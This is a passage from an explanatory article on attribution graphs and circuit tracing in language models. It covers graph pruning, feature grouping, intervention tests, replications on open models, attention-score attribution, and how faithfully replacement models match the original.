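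Calculating all the edges into one node takes one backward pass through the model, so the amount of computation grows with the number of active features. For long prompts, researchers can start from the output and calculate incoming edges only for the nodes that seem most influential so far.

### Pruning the graph and grouping its features

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output. They take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node to add up to 1. In the invented example, "Texas" gets 0.40, "capital" 0.48 and the error node 0.12. They combine these shares along all paths to the output, as CAGE does for tokens. By default, they keep the most influential nodes until these account for 80% of the total influence, then prune the remaining edges in a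 similar way. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

Pruning makes the explanation less complete. The researchers measure this with a completeness score, which is the fraction of the nodes' inputs that come from features and tokens that are still in the graph. Inputs to influential nodes count for more, and everything pruned counts as error. For one prompt in which the model completes an invented acronym, they report these values:

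| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by only 0.04, while cutting it from 55 to 27 lowers completeness by 0.12, even though far fewer nodes are removed. The default graph has 55 nodes to interpret and is missing 30% of the weighted inputs.

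Researchers then label each remaining feature by looking at the passages on which it is active, the output tokens it promotes, and its neighbours in the graph. Features in early layers usually respond to particular words, and those in late layers usually promote particular words. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take longer to label.

Several features often play the same role on a given prompt. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers combine such features into a supernode by hand. They tried to automate this by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or similar edges, but no automatic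 method produced all the groupings they needed.

The simple diagrams in the two papers show only some of these supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that recognise a sum as a mathematics problem. They did not measure how much of the output the selected parts explain, so the completeness scores in the table apply to the pruned graphs, not the diagrams.

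### Testing the graph on the original model

Everything so far describes the local replacement model. To test whether the original model works the same way, researchers change the strength of a supernode's features and insert the result into the original model. Their method, constrained patching, changes the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers and holds them at the new values. MLPs after that range compute as usual, while attention patterns stay fixed throughout.

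Some results of this test are certain in advance. Suppose the graph has a path from feature A to feature B to feature C and then to an output token. If B lies within the range of changed layers, suppressing A lowers B by the amount on the edge, because the edge and the intervention measure the same linear effect. Changes in C and the output are not guaranteed in this way, so they provide a real test of the graph. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the output the most important evidence, because they are easy to interpret and don't depend on these details of the method.

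In many experiments, the researchers set a feature to the negative of its normal value, or to a larger negative multiple, because setting it to zero changed the output too little. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so removing a feature leaves some of the mechanism in place.

Suppressing features can also show whether they form a chain or two parallel paths. In the 18-layer model's graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path led from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and another led from the player's name to features about basketball. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode greatly lowered the logit for "basketball" but had much less effect on the other supernode. If the two had formed a chain, suppressing the earlier one would also have suppressed the later one.

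### From Dallas to Austin

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" has two main branches. In one, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". In the other, features for "capital" activate a supernode that the researchers call "say a capital", because it promotes the names of capital cities. The two branches meet at "say Austin", which promotes the word "Austin". Another path runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through "Texas".

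The researchers fixed their labels and groups before running any interventions, so they could not adjust either to fit the results. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the Texas branch but not the capital one. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model continued the sentence with words that weren't capitals.

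These tests support the two branches, but the swap described in the first section is better evidence that the model uses the intermediate step. Replacing "Texas" with "California" made the model answer "Sacramento". The California features were in the same position in the graph for the Oakland prompt as "Texas" is in this one. If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state would not have produced California's capital.

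The swap doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. The activation strength needed to change the answer varied between swaps. It was higher for places that aren't US states, and the researchers suggest that features for such places fit less naturally into a circuit that was processing a state.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also used the method to study how the model writes rhyming couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced "rabbit" back through the graph, they found that features for words that rhyme with "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to write most of the line before looking for a rhyme.

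The researchers then suppressed these features and activated one for "green" from another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. The planned word also affected the words that led up to it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons, and suppressing them made the model write a transition that suited "habit" instead.

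In 25 randomly chosen poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with that word in 70% of cases. This shows that such features can control the ending, but it doesn't measure how often the model plans one without intervention. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned the ending.

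### Replications on open models

Outsiders can't repeat the Haiku experiments because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's weights, but they can try the same method on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs, along with an interface on the website Neuronpedia. Users had soon made more than 7,000 graphs there, according to Lindsey and colleagues in the joint overview by five organisations.

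In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the library, which works with models of up to 14 billion parameters. They also repeat the Dallas experiment on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and find a "Texas" supernode in its graph too. To swap Texas for California, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value, applying the change to layers 16–21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303. The experiment shows that the features can redirect the answer, but because the multiples are so large, it gives little evidence of how strongly the features affect the answer at their normal values. The joint overview reports that Gemma also has shortcut paths straight from Dallas to Austin.

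The company Goodfire tried the method on a task for which researchers already knew much of the mechanism. GPT-2 small should complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Earlier researchers had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a transcoder with 589,824 features and the graph for this one prompt. The graph contained relevant features without the specially designed interventions the earlier work had needed.

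But these features were messier than the neurons. One promoted numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would support 62 even after 90. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 11, and a third promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Goodfire suggests that combining many prompts might remove some of the distracting features. The joint overview attributes the narrow features to the training penalty, which pushes transcoders to keep features inactive. If so, the features captured useful parts of the computation but divided it differently from the model's neurons.

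The rhyme result has been harder to reproduce. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a feature as evidence of planning only if it causes the model to write a particular later word and also causes it to write earlier words that prepare for that word. The second condition excludes cases like "The capital of Texas is Austin", where a feature for "Austin" may already be active at "Texas" but the model would write "is" without it.

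The simplest test used the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" before writing "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of cases that required it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". In the graphs, features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an". Setting the features for the planned word to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many of the errors. This worked even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they seem to have an early form of the same mechanism.

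Hanna and Ameisen tested couplets using 985 first lines on 43 topics. The larger Qwen models found a rhyme more than half the time, and the models often had features for the rhyme before writing it. But these features seldom shaped the words leading up to the rhyme, whereas the "rabbit" features in Haiku did, so the planning in Haiku may not be typical of language models. The Qwen result doesn't show that the Haiku finding was wrong, because the models and their transcoders differ.

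Other researchers have adapted the method. *ADAG* (2026) builds graphs from the raw neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so it needs no transcoder. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same edge formula to a version of Gemma 3 that also processes images. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces a single "Wait" that a reasoning model wrote about 1,100 tokens into its work on a mathematics problem, just after reaching the correct answer. The largest contributions came from features that promote words for backtracking.

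### How often does tracing work?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried in Haiku. They say this is difficult to quantify, and the figure depends on which prompts they chose and what they found satisfying. Their published case studies don't show how often the method fails, because they say these are successes and a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect. Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The case studies are therefore evidence that certain mechanisms exist, but not of how common they are.

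A fairer estimate would need many more graphs, and annotating one can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to do the annotation. For each feature, they gave the model five passages on which the feature was active and a list of the words it promotes or suppresses, and the model wrote a short description. The model then sorted the descriptions into supernodes. Annotating a small graph cost about 5 cents, and annotating one with 585 features cost about 60 cents. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes an earlier method that groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts.

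Patel and colleagues made graphs for 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries, in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Automatic annotation by a language model produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of the graphs. In two of the other three, the relevant features were present but the annotating model had not grouped them, and the third had no such features after pruning. Suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely and doubling them made it more likely, including on questions that Gemma had answered wrongly.

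Another test compared the automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs. A language model read a description of each group and had to pick which of ten features belonged to it. It was right 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size. Groups score higher on this test when their members have similar descriptions, but the test can't show which grouping is closer to what the model being studied computes. The automatic method also ignores the edges between features and the features' positions in the prompt.

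The 97% success rate also comes from questions where the researchers knew which intermediate step to look for. For a more open search, they annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was. They reviewed the top ten and considered two interesting. One snippet read "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active although the text had not mentioned water, and Gemma named the Flathead River as it continued the text.

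## What do attribution graphs leave out?

An attribution graph can miss the decisive part of a computation, as several graphs published by Ameisen and colleagues do. In some, the decisive step was which tokens an attention head attended to. In others, the transcoder couldn't reproduce what the MLPs did, or the answer depended on a feature that stayed inactive.

### Copying without a reason

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the graph, features for "Sally" where the name first appears have direct edges to the output and to features that promote "Sally" at the end of the text. The model evidently copied the name, but the graph doesn't explain why it copied from that token and not from "visiting" or "sad".

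The model probably attends to "Sally" because of induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Here the current token is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed the earlier "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues had already explained such heads in two-layer models without MLPs, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backwards on this prompt.

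The omission matters more when nobody can easily guess the missing step. The researchers asked Haiku what year World War II ended, with 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. It answered "B", and the graph traced this to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)". That doesn't explain how the model recognised 1945 as the right answer. Investigating further, the researchers found three features that seemed to be active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial, but the graph didn't show how they led to "B".

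These gaps come from holding the attention patterns fixed. Suppose a head reads one earlier position with attention weight $A$ and copies a value $v$ from it, so that it writes $Av$. If the activation $f$ of some feature changes slightly, the head's output changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial (Av)}{\partial f} = A\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial f} + v\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial f} .$$

The term with $\partial v/\partial f$ covers changes in what the head copies, and the term with $\partial A/\partial f$ covers changes in how strongly it attends. Fixing the attention patterns sets $\partial A/\partial f$ to zero, so the graph assigns no effect to a feature that works only by redirecting attention. In the Sally example, the graph can show the effect of copying "Sally" but not how "Aunt" helps direct attention to it.

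A token with little influence in a graph may still be important. When the 18-layer model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the graph showed almost no influence from the word "National" on the output. The researchers suspect that the word worked mainly by affecting attention patterns.

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they leave out how the model computes them. The method's developers chose case studies in which attention wasn't central, and say that in many other cases this omission made their graphs essentially useless. Hanna and Ameisen accepted the same limitation in their 2026 study of planning, which also froze attention patterns.

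### Splitting an attention score into pairs

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a method for explaining attention patterns, which they call QK attribution. It starts from the score that a head computes for each pair of positions before the softmax turns scores into attention weights. If $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position doing the attending and $x_k$ the residual stream at the position it might attend to, the score is a dot product between a query and a key. Sparse autoencoders rewrite both vectors as sums of features, and multiplying out the product gives

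$$x_q^{T} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_i \sum_j f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\; d_i^{T} W_{QK}\, d_j \;+\; \text{remaining terms},$$

where $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, and $f_i$ and $d_i$ are a feature's strength and direction. The remaining terms involve the autoencoders' constants and errors. Each term in the double sum measures how much one feature on the query side and one on the key side together raised or lowered the score.

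The researchers used the method on a longer version of the Sally prompt, in which Haiku sees "Aunt Mary Sue" and later continues "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Here are some invented numbers for the score between the last "Mary" and "Sue":

| Query-side feature | Key side: "token after 'Mary'" | Key side: "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0.2 | 2.0 |

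The four entries add up to 5.3. Kamath and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real model, where the two matching pairs contributed strongly and the other combinations contributed little. Scoring each feature separately would miss this pattern, because the effect of a key-side feature depends on which features are active on the query side.

The disadvantage is that the number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of active features. If 100 features are active at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for every two positions it compares. A 15-token prompt has 120 combinations of a token with itself or an earlier token, which makes 1.2 million terms for a single head. Researchers can sort the terms by size and read only the largest, but they also need to know which heads to examine.

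An ordinary attribution graph doesn't provide this information. Each of its edges adds up all the routes between two features, including chains of heads in different layers, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Information on such an edge can pass through at most one attention layer, so head $h$ contributes

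$$a_s\, a_t\,\big(d_t^{T}\, W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, d_s\big)\, A_h(p_s, p_t),$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, $p_s$ and $p_t$ are their positions, and $A_h$ is the head's attention weight between them. The researchers call this contribution a head loading. They look for the heads with the largest loadings on an edge and then use QK attribution to explain why those heads attended where they did.

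This design gives up an advantage of transcoders, because edges that pass through an MLP are no longer linear and so may describe the model's behaviour only very close to the prompt. The researchers also tried keeping the edges linear by adding trained features for the attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the results.

### What the pairs revealed

In the Sally example, the heads that carried the name to the end of the text attended to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had earlier marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by copying information from the "Aunt" before it. Those heads responded to a first name on the query side and a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side.

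To test this account, the researchers changed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where selected heads used them to compute attention. When they removed the features there, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to make these changes at about 3% to 10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensated, as in the self-repair experiments described earlier. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

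For the question about World War II, the method found heads that attend to tokens with an active "correct answer" feature. These heads do this to some extent in any context, but more strongly when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this mechanism by weakening the feature at option B and adding it at A or C, and they report that the results supported it.

This explains why the model attended to B, but only part of how it identified 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seem to draw on features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for the end of the war in the question. Error nodes hid the rest of the information from other tokens, so the researchers couldn't trace it further.

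The method also confirmed that some of Haiku's attention heads help it find opposites. In French, the model completes "the opposite of 'small' is" with "large", and the original graph showed that features for "small" activated features for "large", but not why. The edges between them passed through a limited set of heads, which depended partly on query-side features for the idea of an opposite. Suppressing those features made the model offer synonyms of "small".

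Haiku says "Yes" when asked if a banana is yellow and "No" when asked if it is red. The researchers expected it to work out that bananas are yellow and then compare that colour with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. One group of attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and activated features for plausible properties. Another group did so when they didn't match, and activated features for statements that don't fit together.

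An ordinary graph would obscure this mechanism because it adds up the contributions of all the heads. The answers to the two prompts differed because different heads carried the information, not because the features on "banana" varied somewhat. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Increasing the output of a single head could also reverse the answer.

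The same heads helped Haiku tell that 18 + 5 = 23 is correct and 18 + 6 = 23 is not. The heads responded to a feature for numbers spaced five apart, and again the researchers found no clear sign that the model first calculated the sum. They call their conclusion preliminary because they don't know how many kinds of property these heads can check. They also don't report how often QK attribution gives a useful explanation on prompts they didn't select.

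### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains a token's attention score, but the attention the token receives also depends on the other tokens' scores. Suppose "Sally" has a score of 5 and three other tokens each have a score of 2. The softmax gives "Sally" 87% of the attention. If one of the other scores rises to 5, the share for "Sally" falls to 48%, although its own score and the feature pairs behind it haven't changed. Explaining the fall requires looking at the token whose score rose.

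Negative contributions matter for the same reason. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) traced signals between heads, but followed only positive contributions and only heads that gave one token at least half of their attention. It notes that negative contributions were important in determining when a head did not attend strongly to a token. Kamath and colleagues calculate negative contributions for every position, but finding the important ones still requires manual inspection.

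The induction experiment also left out the effect of word order. If a text mentions several aunts, for example, the model may need to attend to the most recent one. Many models encode positions by rotating the queries and keys, which adds an influence on the attention scores that isn't present in the residual stream. The basic method can be extended to such models.

### Replacing attention as well

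Since transcoders can stand in for MLPs, an obvious next step is to train a readable substitute for attention. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an attempt to do this with a layer containing many simple heads. Some heads were readable, including ones that seemed to perform induction, but the researchers couldn't overcome difficulties in training the layer. They ask readers to treat these results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

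Their other experiments suggest that the model spreads a single attention function across several heads, and even across layers, so looking at individual heads may be misleading. They trained features that combine the attention patterns of several heads in a layer, then restricted each feature to one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. An autoencoder trained on two attention layers together also needed roughly half as many active features as separate autoencoders for each layer. However, these methods reuse the model's attention patterns or describe only the information attention carries, so they can't explain how the patterns form.

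*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, a substitute for attention layers that uses many small heads but keeps only a few active at a time. The paper combined Lorsa with transcoders to replace both the attention layers and the MLPs of a two-layer model. The resulting graph showed induction clearly, but the model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour.

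OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has since applied this approach to Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and calls the result a complete replacement model. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone could make graphs with it on the Neuronpedia website, and showed one for the Dallas prompt. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users can select an attention unit and see which query-side and key-side features, separately and in pairs, contributed most to where it attended. This puts the information that Kamath and colleagues added into the same graph as the transcoder features. The announcement doesn't report how closely the complete replacement model matches Qwen's own outputs, so its advantage over the original method is still hard to judge.

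*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) explains attention without training a substitute. Its method, UNPACK, divides attention scores among the earlier heads and MLPs that wrote to the residual stream. It works backwards from the output through these components, can follow queries, keys and values separately, and needs only one run of the model. On the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", UNPACK recovered all three types of connection between heads that Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2 small, including whether each passed through queries, keys or values.

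UNPACK also gave the correct name the highest token score on 97% of prompts in GPT-2 small. Simple copying could produce this result, so Chen and colleagues compared the credit given to the two occurrences of the wrong name. The first kept strong credit and the second lost it, as expected if the model uses the repetition to rule the name out. This pattern didn't appear on control prompts without a repeated name. Chen and colleagues also found it in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The evaluation covers only this well-understood task. UNPACK also treats heads and MLPs as whole units, so it can show that one head affected another's queries but not which concept was involved.

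It may also be possible to simplify the model's own attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes extra training that makes GPT-2's attention patterns sparse. Across ten pruned attribution graphs, explaining 90% of the attribution through attention then took an average of 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution, compared with more than 40 before. These simpler explanations apply to the retrained model and may not describe how the original worked.

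*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* reduces the number of interactions without retraining the model. It finds small sets of directions along which queries and keys match, then divides attention scores among them. In large language models, some of these directions corresponded to categories of meaning and others to binding, which tracks which items belong together.

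### Activity that the features miss

Errors in the transcoder can make a graph unreadable even if attention is easy to explain. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a harmful request with scrambled spelling and irregular capital letters. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active as it began its reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which have no incoming edges, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the request. They weren't surprised that the transcoder did badly on text so unlike its usual training data.

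On ordinary text, the best transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. This is the difference between the transcoder's outputs and the MLPs' outputs, relative to the size of the latter. The error for Haiku was 21.7%, although its transcoder used more features per token (235 against 88). Allowing more active features would generally reduce the error but make the graphs harder to read.

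These percentages don't show how often the transcoder would change the model's answer. A small error in one layer alters the input to the next, and the transcoder was trained only on inputs from the original model, so errors can build up. The uncorrected replacement model from the previous section matched the 18-layer model's next token on only 50% of the test prompts, which excluded very easy predictions and cases where the original model was wrong.

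For individual graphs, Ameisen and colleagues use two other measures. The completeness score, described earlier, is the weighted share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from errors. The replacement score is the fraction of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes.

The invented "Austin" feature from the previous section shows the difference. It got 40% of its input from "Texas", 48% from "capital" and 12% from an error node. Suppose it is the output's only input, and that 70% of the input to "Texas" and 90% of the input to "capital" come directly from tokens, with errors supplying the rest. The replacement score is then

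$$0.40 \times 0.70 + 0.48 \times 0.90 = 0.71 .$$

To find completeness for the three features, we weight the "Austin" feature by 1, "Texas" by 0.40 and "capital" by 0.48:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.88 + 0.40 \times 0.70 + 0.48 \times 0.90}{1 + 0.40 + 0.48} = 0.85 .$$

Errors along a path compound in the replacement score but not in completeness, which counts each well-explained step. The gap between the two scores is often larger in graphs with more steps. If each step keeps 80% of the influence, a two-step path keeps 64% and a four-step path keeps 41%.

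The 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph for this one prompt, built with cross-layer transcoders, had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. Across the researchers' test prompts, switching to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores the most. Adding features also helped, but with diminishing returns.

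A better replacement score doesn't always mean a more accurate transcoder. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs on 100 prompts. The design with the worst reconstruction error had the second-best replacement score, which the paper attributes to its 452 active features per token. Between two designs that each had 360, the paper's own cross-layer design beat the per-layer one by 0.04 on replacement but only 0.008 on completeness.

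The scores also don't measure whether anyone can understand the graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph of all a model's neurons has a replacement score of 1, because it leaves no MLP activity unexplained. Such a graph would usually have far too many nodes to read. The paper therefore compared transcoders with MLPs restricted to a small number of active neurons. At 10 to 100 active units, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but another type of transcoder did not. Ameisen and colleagues found that both of their transcoder designs clearly outperformed neurons, so the advantage may depend on how researchers train the transcoders and select the neurons.

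Researchers are also testing other substitutes for MLPs. An update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes MOLTs, which represent an MLP as a collection of simpler transformations. The researchers found that MOLTs were more efficient to train than transcoders and closer to the model's own mechanism. However, MOLTs need another method, such as a sparse autoencoder, to supply the features they transform. The next section examines how closely substitutes match the model's mechanism.

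Neither graph score measures mistakes in the labels people give features. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for addition features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Using only ordinary text passages, they had labeled one feature as responding to any sum ending in 5, when it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be more common for features related to refusal, which can't be checked against a complete set of examples.

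The scores don't reflect missing explanations of attention either. A graph for the Sally prompt could have no error nodes and a perfect score on both measures and still not explain why the model attended to "Sally".

### Features that stayed inactive

A graph can also leave out a feature because something else kept it from activating. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features in Haiku, which promote saying that it can't answer a question. Features for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress them. If Haiku invents an answer, researchers may therefore need to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

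Suppose such a feature has a threshold of 1. The form of the question contributes 3 to its pre-activation, and a feature for a familiar name contributes −4. The total is −1, so the feature's activation is 0. Its outgoing edges are also 0, so it doesn't appear in the graph. Without the familiar name, the pre-activation would be 3 and the feature would push the model toward declining to answer. The graph for the familiar name can show what supported the answer, but not that the model would otherwise have declined.

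Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph and calculate which other features suppressed it, but choosing one from tens of millions is difficult. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about a known person, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about an unknown one, "Michael Batkin", and looked for features active on at least one prompt in each pair. The "can't answer" features were active for the unknown name, so the researchers knew which inactive features to examine when the name was familiar.

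Researchers therefore need some idea of what might be missing before they can construct the pair of prompts. They lose part of the main advantage of attribution graphs, which can reveal an unexpected mechanism from a single prompt. The choice of prompts also limits what they find, as it does in activation patching. Comparing a known name with an unknown one may reveal features related to familiarity, but it won't reveal a feature that stays inactive for both.

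Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic approach, in which researchers remove active features one at a time and record which inactive ones switch on. This could miss features that are suppressed by more than one source. If two features each contributed −4 in the example above, the total would be −5. Removing either one would raise the total only to −1, so the "can't answer" feature would stay inactive.

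Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve the problem either. The fixed weights between features include many large values that never affect the model, because the features are never active together. To reduce this interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the fixed weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by a measure of how often and how strongly they are active together:

$$V'_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\; V_{ij},$$

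where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activations and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many tokens. If feature $i$ always prevents feature $j$ from activating, the product $a_i a_j$ is always 0. The adjusted weight is therefore also 0, however strongly one feature suppresses the other.

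## Do the traced connections match the model's own mechanism?

Even a graph with no error nodes that explained every attention pattern would still describe the replacement model rather than the original. Training rewards a transcoder for reproducing an MLP's output with few active features, regardless of how it computes that output. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list in different ways. A replacement is mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanism as the part it replaces.

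A cross-layer transcoder has to match the output of every MLP, not just the model's final answer. Ameisen and colleagues hope that this requirement, together with varied training text, makes the transcoder less likely to learn a different mechanism from the model's. But they point out that a transcoder could reproduce its training data perfectly and still learn a different function, with the difference showing only on unusual inputs.

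The local replacement model matches the original exactly on one prompt, and the researchers compare it to approximating a curve near a single point. For example, the line $2x - 1$ touches the curve $x^2$ at $x = 1$, where both equal 1. At $x = 1.1$ they are still close, at 1.20 and 1.21, but at $x = 3$ the line gives 5 and the curve gives 9. To find out how closely the two models agree away from the starting point, researchers have to make the same change in both and compare the results.

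### Comparing the replacement with the original

Ameisen and colleagues used graphs from the 18-layer model to predict the effects of removing features. On 20 prompts, they removed every feature in the graph and recorded how much the activity of later features changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features, counting indirect paths. The average Spearman rank correlation was 0.72.

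The graph is a fairly good guide to which features affect which others, but one ranking leaves about half of the variation in the other unexplained. Self-repair in the original model could account for some of the mismatch. The test also ignores signs, because the researchers compute influence from absolute values. A graph could score just as well if it showed one feature supporting another that it actually suppresses.

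A second experiment compared the models as a whole. The researchers made the same change to the residual stream of both models at one token position, with attention patterns frozen, and measured what happened at each later layer. If $\delta$ is the resulting change in the original model and $\hat{\delta}$ the change in the local replacement model, the two measures are

$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{\delta \cdot \hat{\delta}}{\|\delta\|\,\|\hat{\delta}\|}, \qquad \text{normalised error} = \frac{\|\hat{\delta} - \delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2}.$$

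Cosine similarity is 1 when the changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. One layer after the intervention, the similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised error was about 0.4. For the largest transcoder, the similarity ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of change.

These two figures are consistent with each other. If both changes have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance between them is $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. So the averages are what we would expect if the replacement model got the size of the change roughly right but its direction wrong by about 37 degrees.

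The errors grew over later layers. The direction became gradually less accurate, but the size could become catastrophically wrong, especially with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect that layer normalisation is the cause. In the original model, a change that enlarges the residual stream also enlarges the number the model divides by, which limits the effect. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the number from the unchanged run, so it lacks this limit.

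Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their predictions are reasonably good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers after it. A graph is therefore more reliable for connections between features in nearby layers than for an early feature's effect on the output, unless someone has tested that effect separately.

### Coarse tests and built-in agreement

Those results and the successful experiments on Dallas, Texas and Austin can both be right, although they seem to conflict. One reason is that the case studies tested much less precise predictions. Researchers usually changed a whole supernode and checked whether other supernodes and the output moved in the expected direction.

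Suppose the graph shows three features in a supernode contributing 3, 1 and −1 to a later feature, while in the original model each contributes 1. Removing all three lowers the later feature by 3 in both cases. The experiment would confirm the supernode's role even though the graph had the wrong contribution for two of the three features, including the wrong sign for one.

The researchers also typically tried the intervention over several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. This makes an effect easier to find if there is one, but it also gives the graph's prediction several chances to be confirmed. In principle, a graph predicts how changing any feature at any layer will affect every other feature, and the published case studies test only a small part of these predictions.

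Some of the agreement is also built into the procedure. As described earlier, the direct effect of one feature on another nearly has to match the graph when attention patterns are frozen. The experiment behind the 0.72 correlation also held MLP outputs at precomputed values over three layers, starting at the ablated feature's layer, so the measured effects between features within those layers could hardly differ from the graph. Comparing whole models is a harder test, because the original model's MLPs respond to the change in their own way.

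### Shorter paths and missing steps

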